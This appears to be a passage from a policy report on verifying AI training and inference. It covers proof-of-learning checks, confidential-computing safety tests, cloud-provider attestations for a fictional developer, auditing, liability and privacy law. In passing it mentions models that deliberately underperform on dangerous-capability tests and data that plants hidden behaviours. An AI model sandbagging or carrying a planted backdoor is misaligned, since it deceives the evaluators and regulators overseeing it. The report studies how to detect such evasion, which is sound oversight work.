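Researchers found a weakness in proof of learning that matters to regulators. A developer could fake training records with less computation than honest training requires, for example by choosing "random" starting weights that were already close to the final ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a defence in which the developer calculates a hash of its whole data set and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one example would completely change the order, so the developer could not easily invent another data set that led to the same model.

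A model briefly memorises text it has just been trained on, so it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. The verifier then takes 1% of the examples from each segment and checks whether this improvement appears at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, which would be about 560,000 GPU-hours for the 90-day run.

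Researchers tried this test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The test exposed a record that joined two training runs, because the model's memorization of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. It also exposed checkpoints faked by averaging other checkpoints, and training segments in which the developer had left out some of the data it claimed to use.

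Choi and colleagues' method could not directly detect secret extra data, because a verifier cannot test for text it doesn't have. But the extra training moved the weights further than usual, and the verifier could use this to choose which segments of training to repeat. In one experiment, adding 5% of computer code to a segment of ordinary web text was enough to cause a noticeable change. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could still avoid detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. Their method therefore can't rule out that a developer secretly trained on a copyrighted book or a few examples that plant a hidden behaviour.

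Cloud provider records limit how much data a developer can hide. Training on twice as much data takes about twice the computing, which the provider would notice if it knew the declared amount. It would probably miss one per cent more data, because the extra computing would be well within the uncertainty about utilisation.

The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist when training starts and the developer can't fix its order in advance. The verifier also has to see the data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated cluster that both sides trust, but they did not build one.

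### Signing the result of a safety test

Confidential computing lets an outside tester evaluate a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, which the developer might otherwise train the model to answer.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. The test works like this:

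1. One side starts a confidential virtual machine with an H100 on Google's cloud.
2. Each side gets a signed hash of the machine's software and compares it with the version it expected.
3. Google uploads the encrypted weights, and AVERI uploads the encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the machine.
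5. The machine runs the test, releases the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

For a regulator, the trial's main weakness is that Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that checked the signed reports. The model also needed proprietary Google software that AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. The result would be more convincing if the developer used another company's cloud and an independent laboratory checked the signatures. Larger models would need several servers, for which confidential computing is less mature.

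A signed score would not reveal that a model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or that a developer released a different model from the one it submitted. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem. Its system publishes the test result with hashes of the model and the questions, then attaches a signed statement to every answer the model gives the public, so users can check that the answer came from the tested model.

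Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because Amazon's confidential system did not include GPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second. The researchers expect GPUs with confidential computing to lower the cost overhead to as little as fivefold.

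### Confirming which model is in use

A verifier can also check the served model by recalculating a sample of its answers. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, the users' questions and the answers they got. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the verifier also needs the random seed, the number the computer used to generate those choices.

Karvonen and colleagues feed the question and answer into a trusted copy of the model and predict each token using the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model. Most mismatches come from rounding differences, which arise when computers add the same numbers in different orders. The verifier therefore measures how far the answers differ from its predictions across many tokens.

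Using 300 tokens of output, this method almost perfectly distinguished ordinary models from cheaper copies with their weights rounded to 4 bits. It was less accurate at detecting a slight change in randomness when a 30-billion-parameter model ran on a mixture of chips. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking an answer is usually three to five times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished answer all at once.

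The check would also reveal honest mistakes. Anthropic once took weeks to discover a fault in its service that could make Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers often need not tolerate rounding differences. A verifier can usually reproduce a calculation exactly if it knows the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched every intermediate value of a 4-billion-parameter model in nearly all the tests. The exceptions were short texts on the H100, for which Nvidia's software sometimes used a proprietary method.

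Karvonen and colleagues wrote that exact repetition is rarely possible in practice. Their work covers companies that use different equipment and may not disclose it, whereas Cankaya assumes someone records the details. A regulator could require developers to keep those records. It would still need to allow for some variation in the results of some compressed models, because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

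The detection formula applies here too. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya roughly estimates that doing this every day would take at least 30 ordinary processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. But the sample has to come from a complete record. If the developer chooses which answers to submit, it can run the approved model for the verifier and another one for everybody else.

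### Declared and undeclared work

A developer could pass all these checks and still train a second model in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on the work a developer has declared from checks that it did no undeclared work, and divides each kind of check in two. The table adds what a cloud provider could contribute.

| Question | How to check | What the cloud provider could add |
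|---|---|---|
| Did the declared training and answers happen as reported? | Re-run segments, recalculate answers | Similar chips for the verifier, and a log of when the developer's chips were allocated |
| Does the declared model meet the rules? | Signed safety tests, checks on training data | Confidential hardware, but little evidence of its own |
| Do the declared jobs account for all the use of known data centres? | Compare them with GPU-hours, power and network traffic | A list of its machines and a record of who had them |
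| Are there other data centres or chips? | Whistleblowers, intelligence, tracking of chips | Very little |

The provider's records matter most for the third question. Suppose the developer with the 90-day rental declares one training run of 30 million GPU-hours, and the verifier confirms it. The provider billed for 43.2 million, so 13.2 million remain unexplained. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have done 1.9 × 10^25 operations in that time, enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, but the verifier wouldn't know to ask for one without the provider's figure.

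Network traffic could narrow this down further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs matched those hashes. The hashes would also give the verifier the complete record it needs to sample answers fairly. A cloud provider could install the device and let inspectors examine it, but the paper only outlines a design.

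### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a scheme of verified disclosures covering all of a company's computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) presents the scheme as a first step towards "pacing", deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research would need such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored computers. The scheme counts experiments as well as large training runs, because companies that delayed only the runs could keep improving their methods and then advance suddenly once the delay ended.

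Dean and Larsen published the detailed method a week later. Each company would keep a database of all its jobs, recording each job's GPU-hours, chip type, time and user or owner. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data sets and any AI agents the job started. When a model answers questions, the company would record which model it was, the number of tokens and whether the answers were later used in training. It would also keep the text of the conversation unless it had promised not to.

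The company would then use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes its models more capable from work that does not. Training, data generation and experiments with better algorithms would count as capabilities work, as would safety research that also improved capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of this category and that many cases would be hard to classify. The company would estimate idle computing separately.

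A company might publish a disclosure every two weeks. In one example, 64% of its computing goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and most of the rest to serving customers, while 7% is idle. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its other research projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. This would discourage it from labeling capabilities work as other research.

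According to Lifland, an outside auditor would check that the computing it can see matches the company's figures and that the company has no other computing. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough, by Heim and colleagues' estimate, for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. The disclosures could therefore show that a company had greatly reduced its research, but not that it had trained no frontier model.

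The scheme appears to give cloud providers no duties. The AI company keeps the log, classifies the work and publishes the figures, and the auditor checks them. But cloud providers could help close one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, the use of outside computing. An auditor could add up the computing reported in signed statements from all the company's providers and compare the total with the company's database. Providers could also check the idle share against their power readings. They could not help much with classification, because an experiment to make a model safer may look the same from outside as one to make it more capable.

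### Whether to start with inference

Inference is easier to verify than training because its records are small and a verifier can check one answer without repeating the work that came before it. Training software also more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although Cankaya notes that developers can choose software that does not. A regulator could start by checking which models are in use and rely on safety tests of finished models until better methods for verifying training are ready.

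Checks on inference alone would miss training, the activity that compute thresholds are meant to regulate. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that governments that banned large training runs would need a way to check a claim that certain chips were only running models. Correct answers from some chips would not show what the others were doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that existing prototypes for checking inference would probably do little to slow training, though its author later judged that stronger versions could be built at short notice.

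Whether to check training or inference first depends on the law. A regulator that wants to know whether the public is using the model it tested can start with inference. If the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the regulator needs evidence about training, and for now the cloud provider's GPU-hour records are much easier to obtain than a re-run of the developer's training.

No one appears to have tested any of these methods on a frontier training run. The SciCheck tests used networks at least a million times smaller than a 500-billion-parameter model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from only one type of chip, Nvidia's H200. Interest is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May workshop on outside evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

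In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade checks based on chips and network devices until researchers made substantial progress. They thought staff interviews and whistleblower protection could begin with much less preparation. In a non-expert's overview of the field dated 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) still considered the technical tools unready. If a treaty paused training today, governments would probably have to shut down data centres and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off.

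## What a filed attestation would say and who answers for it

No government appears to have published a form for cloud providers to attest to a customer's training run. The wording of such a form matters because a single signature would cover facts the provider measured, facts it calculated and facts it was told by the customer.

### A specimen filing

The filing below is an illustration. This time Northlight, the imaginary Norwegian developer, has rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May, and its provider files a statement in June.

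| Field | Specimen wording | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | We verified that our customer is Northlight AS, a company registered in Norway. | Its own check of the company register |
| Owners | Northlight told us that its founder owns 40% and one investor owns 30%. We checked both names against company records. | The developer, with a partial check |
| Site | We supplied all the chips from one data centre in Ohio. | Its own records |
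| Chips | We allocated 20,000 Nvidia H100s from 1 March to 29 May. | Its own records |
| GPU-hours | We allocated 43.2 million GPU-hours. We did not subtract idle time. | Its own records |
| Workload | Northlight told us that it trained one model. Our network and power records are consistent with training. | The developer, with a partial check |
| Training compute | We estimate 4.6 × 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes one model, 30% to 50% utilisation and, as Northlight told us, 16-bit numbers. The chips could have performed at most 3.1 × 10^26. | Its own calculation, using facts from the developer |
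| Model | Northlight gave us a hash of the final weights. We did not compare it with any file on our machines. | The developer; confirmation would need chip-signed evidence |
| Safety tests | Northlight told us that it sent its test results to the regulator on 10 June. We have not seen them. | The developer |
| Exclusions | This statement does not cover chips that Northlight obtained from other companies or through resellers. | Its own knowledge of the limits |
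| Signatory | I have reviewed the records behind this statement. Chief operating officer. | The person who signs |

The provider writes "allocated" because its logs do not show whether Northlight used every hour. Where it writes "told us", it should also record who at Northlight said so, when, and what the provider did to check. For chip-signed evidence, it would give the number of distinct chips that responded, the date and the verifier's name. The standard report from an H100 covers the chip's firmware and settings, so confirming which model was loaded would require additional software to hash the weights as the chips loaded them.

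A yes-or-no question about whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP would be hard for the signatory to answer, because the estimate is below the threshold but the physical maximum is three times the threshold. The form needs a third answer, stating that the provider considers it unlikely that the run passed the threshold but cannot rule it out, with the assumptions attached.

The rows on the model and the safety tests are the weakest. A reader who sees an executive's signature at the bottom may assume the provider confirmed them. It would probably be better for the developer to attest to those facts in its own filing, under the same reference number as the provider's, so that the regulator can compare the two.

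### When to file and how to join the filings

A filing made before training is a forecast, but it reaches the regulator while the provider can still withhold the chips. The provider can give final figures if it files after training, but by then it is too late to prevent anything. Plans also change after a forecast is filed. SpaceX's contract to supply computing to Anthropic runs to May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. A forecast based on such a contract could be wrong within months.

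Fixed filing dates have a different weakness. If providers filed every 15 April for the previous calendar year, the regulator would learn about Northlight's run more than ten months after it ended. Quarterly filing would be faster, but it would split the run into 14.9 million GPU-hours in March and 28.3 million in April and May, so each filing would need a running total. An event-based duty avoids both problems, but if a provider files nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether it had no large customers or broke the law. Lawmakers could combine the methods by requiring a notice when a customer orders enough chips, a final statement within 30 days of the run's end, and a yearly declaration from every large provider, even one with nothing to report.

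A duty to correct should cover both mistakes and later changes. Suppose the provider discovers in August that a subsidiary of Northlight had rented another 1,000 chips for the same 90 days, which raises the total by 2.16 million GPU-hours, or 5%. The provider should have to file the new figure and explain the mistake, with no penalty if it acts promptly and before the regulator asks.

The proposals and laws described so far would have providers or companies keep records for between two and seven years. The longer period suits AI better because a developer may release a model months after training it and leave it in use for years. The most useful records need not be hard to store. A single power meter taking two readings a second produces about 15.6 million readings in 90 days, which would fit on a laptop.

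If several regulators need the information, a provider could file once in a shared database. The US government planned this for its software-security form, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) running a central repository for all vendors' attestations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

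A shared database would also help the regulator add up one developer's computing across providers. In a May announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, and GPUs in two SpaceX data centres. To join the providers' filings, the regulator would need the same customer number, run number and reporting period in each, with hours listed separately for each type of chip. It would also need to know who owns the chips and where they are. Otherwise, when Microsoft rents chips from a smaller cloud company and rents them out again, both companies could report the same hours and the regulator could count them twice.

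### What an auditor would add

An auditor's attestation report begins with somebody else's statement. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, describes the subject of the report as the responsibility of another party. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities performing attestation services* describes three types of engagement under its standards:

- In an examination, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give an opinion with "reasonable" assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents audit firms, describes this as high but not absolute, and equal to the assurance in an audit of financial statements. The auditor might conclude that the provider's figure of 43.2 million GPU-hours is correct in all material respects.
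- In a review, the auditor does less work and gives "limited" assurance. The conclusion might be that the auditor is not aware of any important change the figure needs.
- In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor performs specific tests and reports what they found, without an opinion. The report might state that the auditor traced 500 machines and found three that the billing database had assigned to another customer.

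A regulator could easily mistake a review for something stronger. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, part of the US government's auditing rules, says that auditors in a review do not do enough work to develop full findings or recommendations. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* says that the evidence for a review may differ from the evidence for an examination only in how much the auditor has to collect.

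An examination suits the GPU-hours because the auditor can compare the total with clear criteria, though the regulator would still have to decide how large an error is material. At 34% utilisation, a 5% error in Northlight's total could hide about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. Experts have not settled how to classify jobs by type of workload, so there the regulator could choose the tests itself and get the results through agreed-upon procedures. Before publishing the results, it would have to check which standard applied. The PCAOB oversees auditors of listed companies, and its *AT Section 201* restricts such reports to the parties that agreed on the procedures. The AICPA has allowed reports for general use since July 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*.

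A regulator can't tell from any of these categories how hard the auditor looked for deliberate deception about AI. For audits of developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show this.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | Could it find a hidden training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Mostly the company's own statements | No |
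| 2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence from the areas it samples, including records of how the company allocates its computing | No |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring and detailed accounts of computing | Yes, if the run is large and the accounts are adequate |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several audit teams, chip-signed evidence, surprise inspections and tests that destroy sample chips | Yes, even a fairly small one |

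When the paper appeared in January 2026, auditors could already work at the first level and had done so in a few pilots. The paper estimated that the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if companies and governments soon invested heavily.

At the second level, an auditor could read all of Northlight's internal computing records and still miss a run that Northlight had left out. A provider's filing addresses this weakness because its total comes from outside the developer.

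### What happened to two earlier certifications

Companies already sign formal statements about technical matters that a government cannot easily inspect. One American requirement to do so has been in force since 2017, and another ended after less than two years.

After a presidential order in May 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain attestations from their software vendors that they followed secure development practices. CISA and OMB published a common form in March 2024. If a vendor could not attest, an agency that wanted to keep using its product had to ask OMB for an extension, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The government could enforce the requirement through its own purchasing. A law on AI chips could create similar pressure by forbidding developers to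 train frontier models with a provider that refuses to attest.

OMB ended the mandate on 23 January 2026. It called the process "unproven and burdensome" and accused the previous administration of putting compliance ahead of real investment in security, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agencies may still use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers, because each agency can now ask for something different.

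Industry opinion does not fully support OMB's criticism. Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* says that SAFECode, the industry group he directs, did not find the form especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security programme would already produce the evidence. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official described rescinding the mandate as the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have measured whether the form made software safer, and the mandate may have been too short for anyone to find out.

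**Cybersecurity in New York.** The New York Department of Financial Services (2016) proposed that banks, insurers and other financial companies certify every year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. It wanted senior managers to take responsibility for cybersecurity. The regulation took effect in March 2017, and companies now file by 15 April. A single deadline makes missing filings easy to spot, but the department has warned companies that its website may time out under the volume of submissions.

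At first companies could only state that they complied, so an executive who knew about a gap had no form they could honestly sign. An amendment added a second form, as Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* told insurance agencies. A company must now either certify that it materially complied or acknowledge that it did not. If it did not, it must also give a timeline for fixing the problem, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance Resource Center*, a vendor's guide. A cloud provider would need the same choice, because customers will sometimes refuse to answer and logs will sometimes be missing.

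New York also requires the company to have enough data and documentation to demonstrate material compliance, and to keep them for five years. Filing without that support is a violation even if the company turns out to have complied. This requirement would work well for computing records, since the provider could keep the allocation log and the calculation with the filing. It has lasted much longer than the federal software form, but no public study appears to have tested whether it prevented any attacks.

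### Who is liable for a false statement

The general federal law on false statements makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully give the government materially false information, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. An executive who signed an attestation reporting 43.2 million GPU-hours while knowing of another 10 million could face prosecution. Relying on a faulty log in good faith would not be a crime under this law, though a separate law might still impose a civil penalty on the company.

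New York applies a stricter test to the company. According to The Art of Service's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.20*, a single act of noncompliance counts as a violation, although the Department of Financial Services considers good faith, cooperation and whether the company fixed the problem when setting a penalty. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* explains that the executive responsible for cybersecurity certifies compliance after reviewing the documents and controls behind the statement, and that a false statement to the department is itself grounds for action.

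The wording of a filing affects who is at fault. If Northlight lied about using 16-bit numbers, a provider that wrote "Northlight told us the run used 16-bit numbers" has still made a true statement, and Northlight is responsible for the lie. If the provider wrote only that "the run used 16-bit numbers", its own statement is false. But a form that let providers attribute everything to customers would protect providers too much. They should have to state the chips, dates and GPU-hours on their own authority.

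A duty that depends on what a provider knows can discourage it from finding out. Suppose Northlight claims that it is only running an existing model. One provider keeps its network logs and runs software that detects training. If the software raises an alarm and the provider ignores it, the provider may count as knowing that the claim is false. A second provider deletes its logs every week and never finds out. Commerce's 2024 definition of knowledge included deliberate avoidance, but a prosecutor would have to show that the second provider deleted the logs to avoid finding out, and the provider could answer that it was saving storage.

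A law can remove much of this advantage by prescribing minimum checks. Both providers would have to keep the same logs, compare them with the customer's description and report any mismatch. A provider that failed to do so would break the law regardless of what it knew.

In return, lawmakers could offer a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties if it meets stated conditions. Trade associations wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's certification. A narrower version would protect a provider only if it had done the required checks, found nothing in its own records that contradicted the customer, and corrected any error promptly. This version would protect the provider from penalties for Northlight's lie about number formats, but not for the provider's own mistake in counting chips. It would give providers a reason to check their records, though some would probably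 do only the minimum.

A provider that hires an auditor would still be responsible for the GPU-hours in its statement, and the auditor would be responsible for whether its work supported its opinion. A clean examination could count as evidence of good faith. A review or a set of agreed-upon procedures should count for less, and none of the three should protect an executive who hid records from the auditor.

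### Providers with a stake in the developer

Many of the providers best placed to attest have invested in the developers they would report on. The table combines figures from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* and the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes.

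| Provider | Developer | Provider's stake | Money from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion | At least $110 billion committed through April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion committed through July 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026 |
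| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% | A cloud contract |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None known | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 |
| SpaceX | xAI | Full ownership | The same company |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they give neither company control, but both have a large financial interest in it. If an unwelcome filing reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on paper. Under the penalties Commerce proposed in 2024, the maximum for a false report on a 90-day rental of 20,000 chips at $2 per GPU-hour would be about $173 million. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if all were converted, although a 12% cap limits when it can convert them.

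The providers also profit when a developer releases a model. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud companies keep a fee on these sales. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). A finding that delayed a release could therefore cost a provider money through both its shares and lost sales.

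Google, Amazon and SpaceX also have the opposite incentive, because their own models compete with Claude. SpaceX rents Anthropic an entire data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* quotes Elon Musk saying that SpaceX might need the capacity back. A provider in this position could gain from a filing that made its customer look suspicious.

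These conflicts of interest matter less when a provider reports GPU-hours than when it judges whether a workload looked like training, because the hours are much harder to misrepresent. To understate them, Amazon would normally have to falsify its invoices or explain why they did not match, and its financial auditors examine the revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors at its second level to avoid depending on one client for revenue, and at its third level to take payment from somebody other than the company they audit. Microsoft could not meet either standard for OpenAI. Its filing would be useful evidence from an interested party, and the regulator should not treat it as an audit.

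Lawmakers could require an independent examination of a provider's report when the provider owns more than, say, 10% of the developer, counting shares it could acquire by converting notes. That would cover Microsoft's reports on OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's on Anthropic, but not Amazon's on OpenAI. A provider below the limit could file a signed report without an examination unless the regulator had a reason to doubt the report.

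SpaceX needs stricter treatment when it reports on xAI. It said in its May prospectus that it was training Grok 5 in its Colossus II data centre, where it also rents capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX could use the same form for xAI and Anthropic, with the head of the data centre signing instead of the head of the AI laboratory, but both executives would work for SpaceX. An auditor would need to account for every chip at the site, including those used by outside customers. Otherwise SpaceX could hide part of Grok's training by counting the chips as idle or as used by another customer.

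### What compliance would cost

No published estimate appears to cover the whole cost of a provider's attestation. The closest figures are in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which gives them with "very high uncertainty". It estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at either of the top two. These audits would cover a developer's safety and security, so an examination of a provider's GPU-hours alone should cost less.

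At $2 per GPU-hour, Northlight's rental costs $86.4 million. A $1 million audit would add about 1.2% to that, but about 6% to a 10^25 FLOP run costing $16 million. The added cost would be negligible for the largest developers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. An audit costing $5 million a year for ten years would be about 0.01% of that.

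The cost of an attestation would depend much more on the evidence required than on the signature. If the law required Northlight to train in confidential mode so that its chips could sign reports, a 13% slowdown would add about $11 million in rent. The provider could fill in the other fields mainly from records it already keeps, though it would still have to pay for lawyers, staff and software to put them into the regulator's format.

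## Customer privacy and constitutional limits

Before filing a statement like the one about Northlight, a provider would have to check what it had promised its customer. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares the commitments of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon promises not to access or use a customer's content without consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and promises not to build backdoors, hidden ways around its own security. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

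These promises mainly protect content, such as code, training data and weights. Microsoft classifies addresses and payment details as non-content data. Amazon and Microsoft also make exceptions for legal demands, so a law could require disclosures that the companies could not make voluntarily.

### Encryption and oversight

Technical design limits what providers can see more than their contracts do. If customers keep their own encryption keys, the provider cannot read the files it stores. With confidential computing, it cannot read a running job either. In Amazon's version, operators have a short list of maintenance commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

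This creates a conflict between two of the roles that Heim and colleagues propose for providers: protecting a developer's weights and checking how it uses the chips. If Northlight trained in confidential mode, its provider could still report 43.2 million GPU-hours and measure the site's power and network traffic. But the provider would probably lose access to the hardware counters that give the best estimate of training compute, because confidential mode blocks most direct readings from an H100. A regulator could forbid confidential mode for large runs, but that would make the weights easier for thieves and dishonest staff to steal.

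The proposed way out is for the customer's hardware to sign a narrow statement and disclose nothing else. Heim and colleagues expect that, after more research, customers could use confidential computing to prove details of their work without revealing sensitive data. For Northlight, it might work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a small program that counts operations.
2. Northlight runs the program in the protected part of each machine, alongside its training job.
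3. At the end of the run, the program adds up the counts and gives one answer, whether the total passed 10^26.
4. The hardware signs that answer and a hash of the program, and the provider forwards them.
5. The regulator checks the signature and the hash.

The regulator would learn one fact about the model without the provider learning anything about it. This would first require building a secure operation counter, which today's chips lack.

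How much privacy customers kept would depend on what the regulator asked. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that a chip's firmware collect only limited information, such as whether a run passed a threshold or snapshots of the weights, and not the training data. A yes-or-no answer about the threshold reveals very little, but a snapshot of the weights is a copy of the developer's most valuable secret, and a hash would often be enough. A regulator could also work out a run's exact total compute by asking about many thresholds, so the law would have to fix the questions in advance.

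### Billing records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A duty to hand over billing records would be much easier to defend under this test than a duty to inspect workloads.

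To obtain billing records, the government would rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government obtained a customer's cheques and deposit slips from a bank. The Supreme Court held that the customer had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dialled. A record of GPU-hours is similar, because a customer has to tell the provider how many chips it wants and the provider needs the figure for its bill. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect such records.

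The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The records revealed far more than cheques do, and the suspect had not really chosen to share them, since people can hardly live without a phone. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended this protection to about two hours of location data stored by Google.

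Lu wrote before the *Chatrie* decision, which probably protects a developer's files more than its billing records. The majority compared the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. Training data and weights fit that description, although the case concerned a person's phone, not a company's files. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would ask whether the government had searched a person's "papers or effects". That test might also protect a developer's files, because cloud contracts leave the developer in control of its data.

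An invoice, by contrast, is the provider's own record. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover a shrinking share of modern data. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning might extend to a person's Amazon purchases, which are closer to a bill for GPU-hours. Some courts have been less protective of privacy. According to Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

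The answer may also depend on how detailed the records are. A total shows only how much computing a developer bought, but a minute-by-minute log could show how many experiments the developer ran and when a new model was nearly ready. If a court decided that such logs were private, a government request for only a few hours of them would still be a search. The majority in *Chatrie* held that even a short request for location data is a search.

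Even then, the Fourth Amendment would prohibit only unreasonable searches. The Court left open whether the warrant in *Chatrie* made that search reasonable. It said officials generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, but a regulator could argue that a routine report on a lawful business has a different purpose.

### Inspecting workloads

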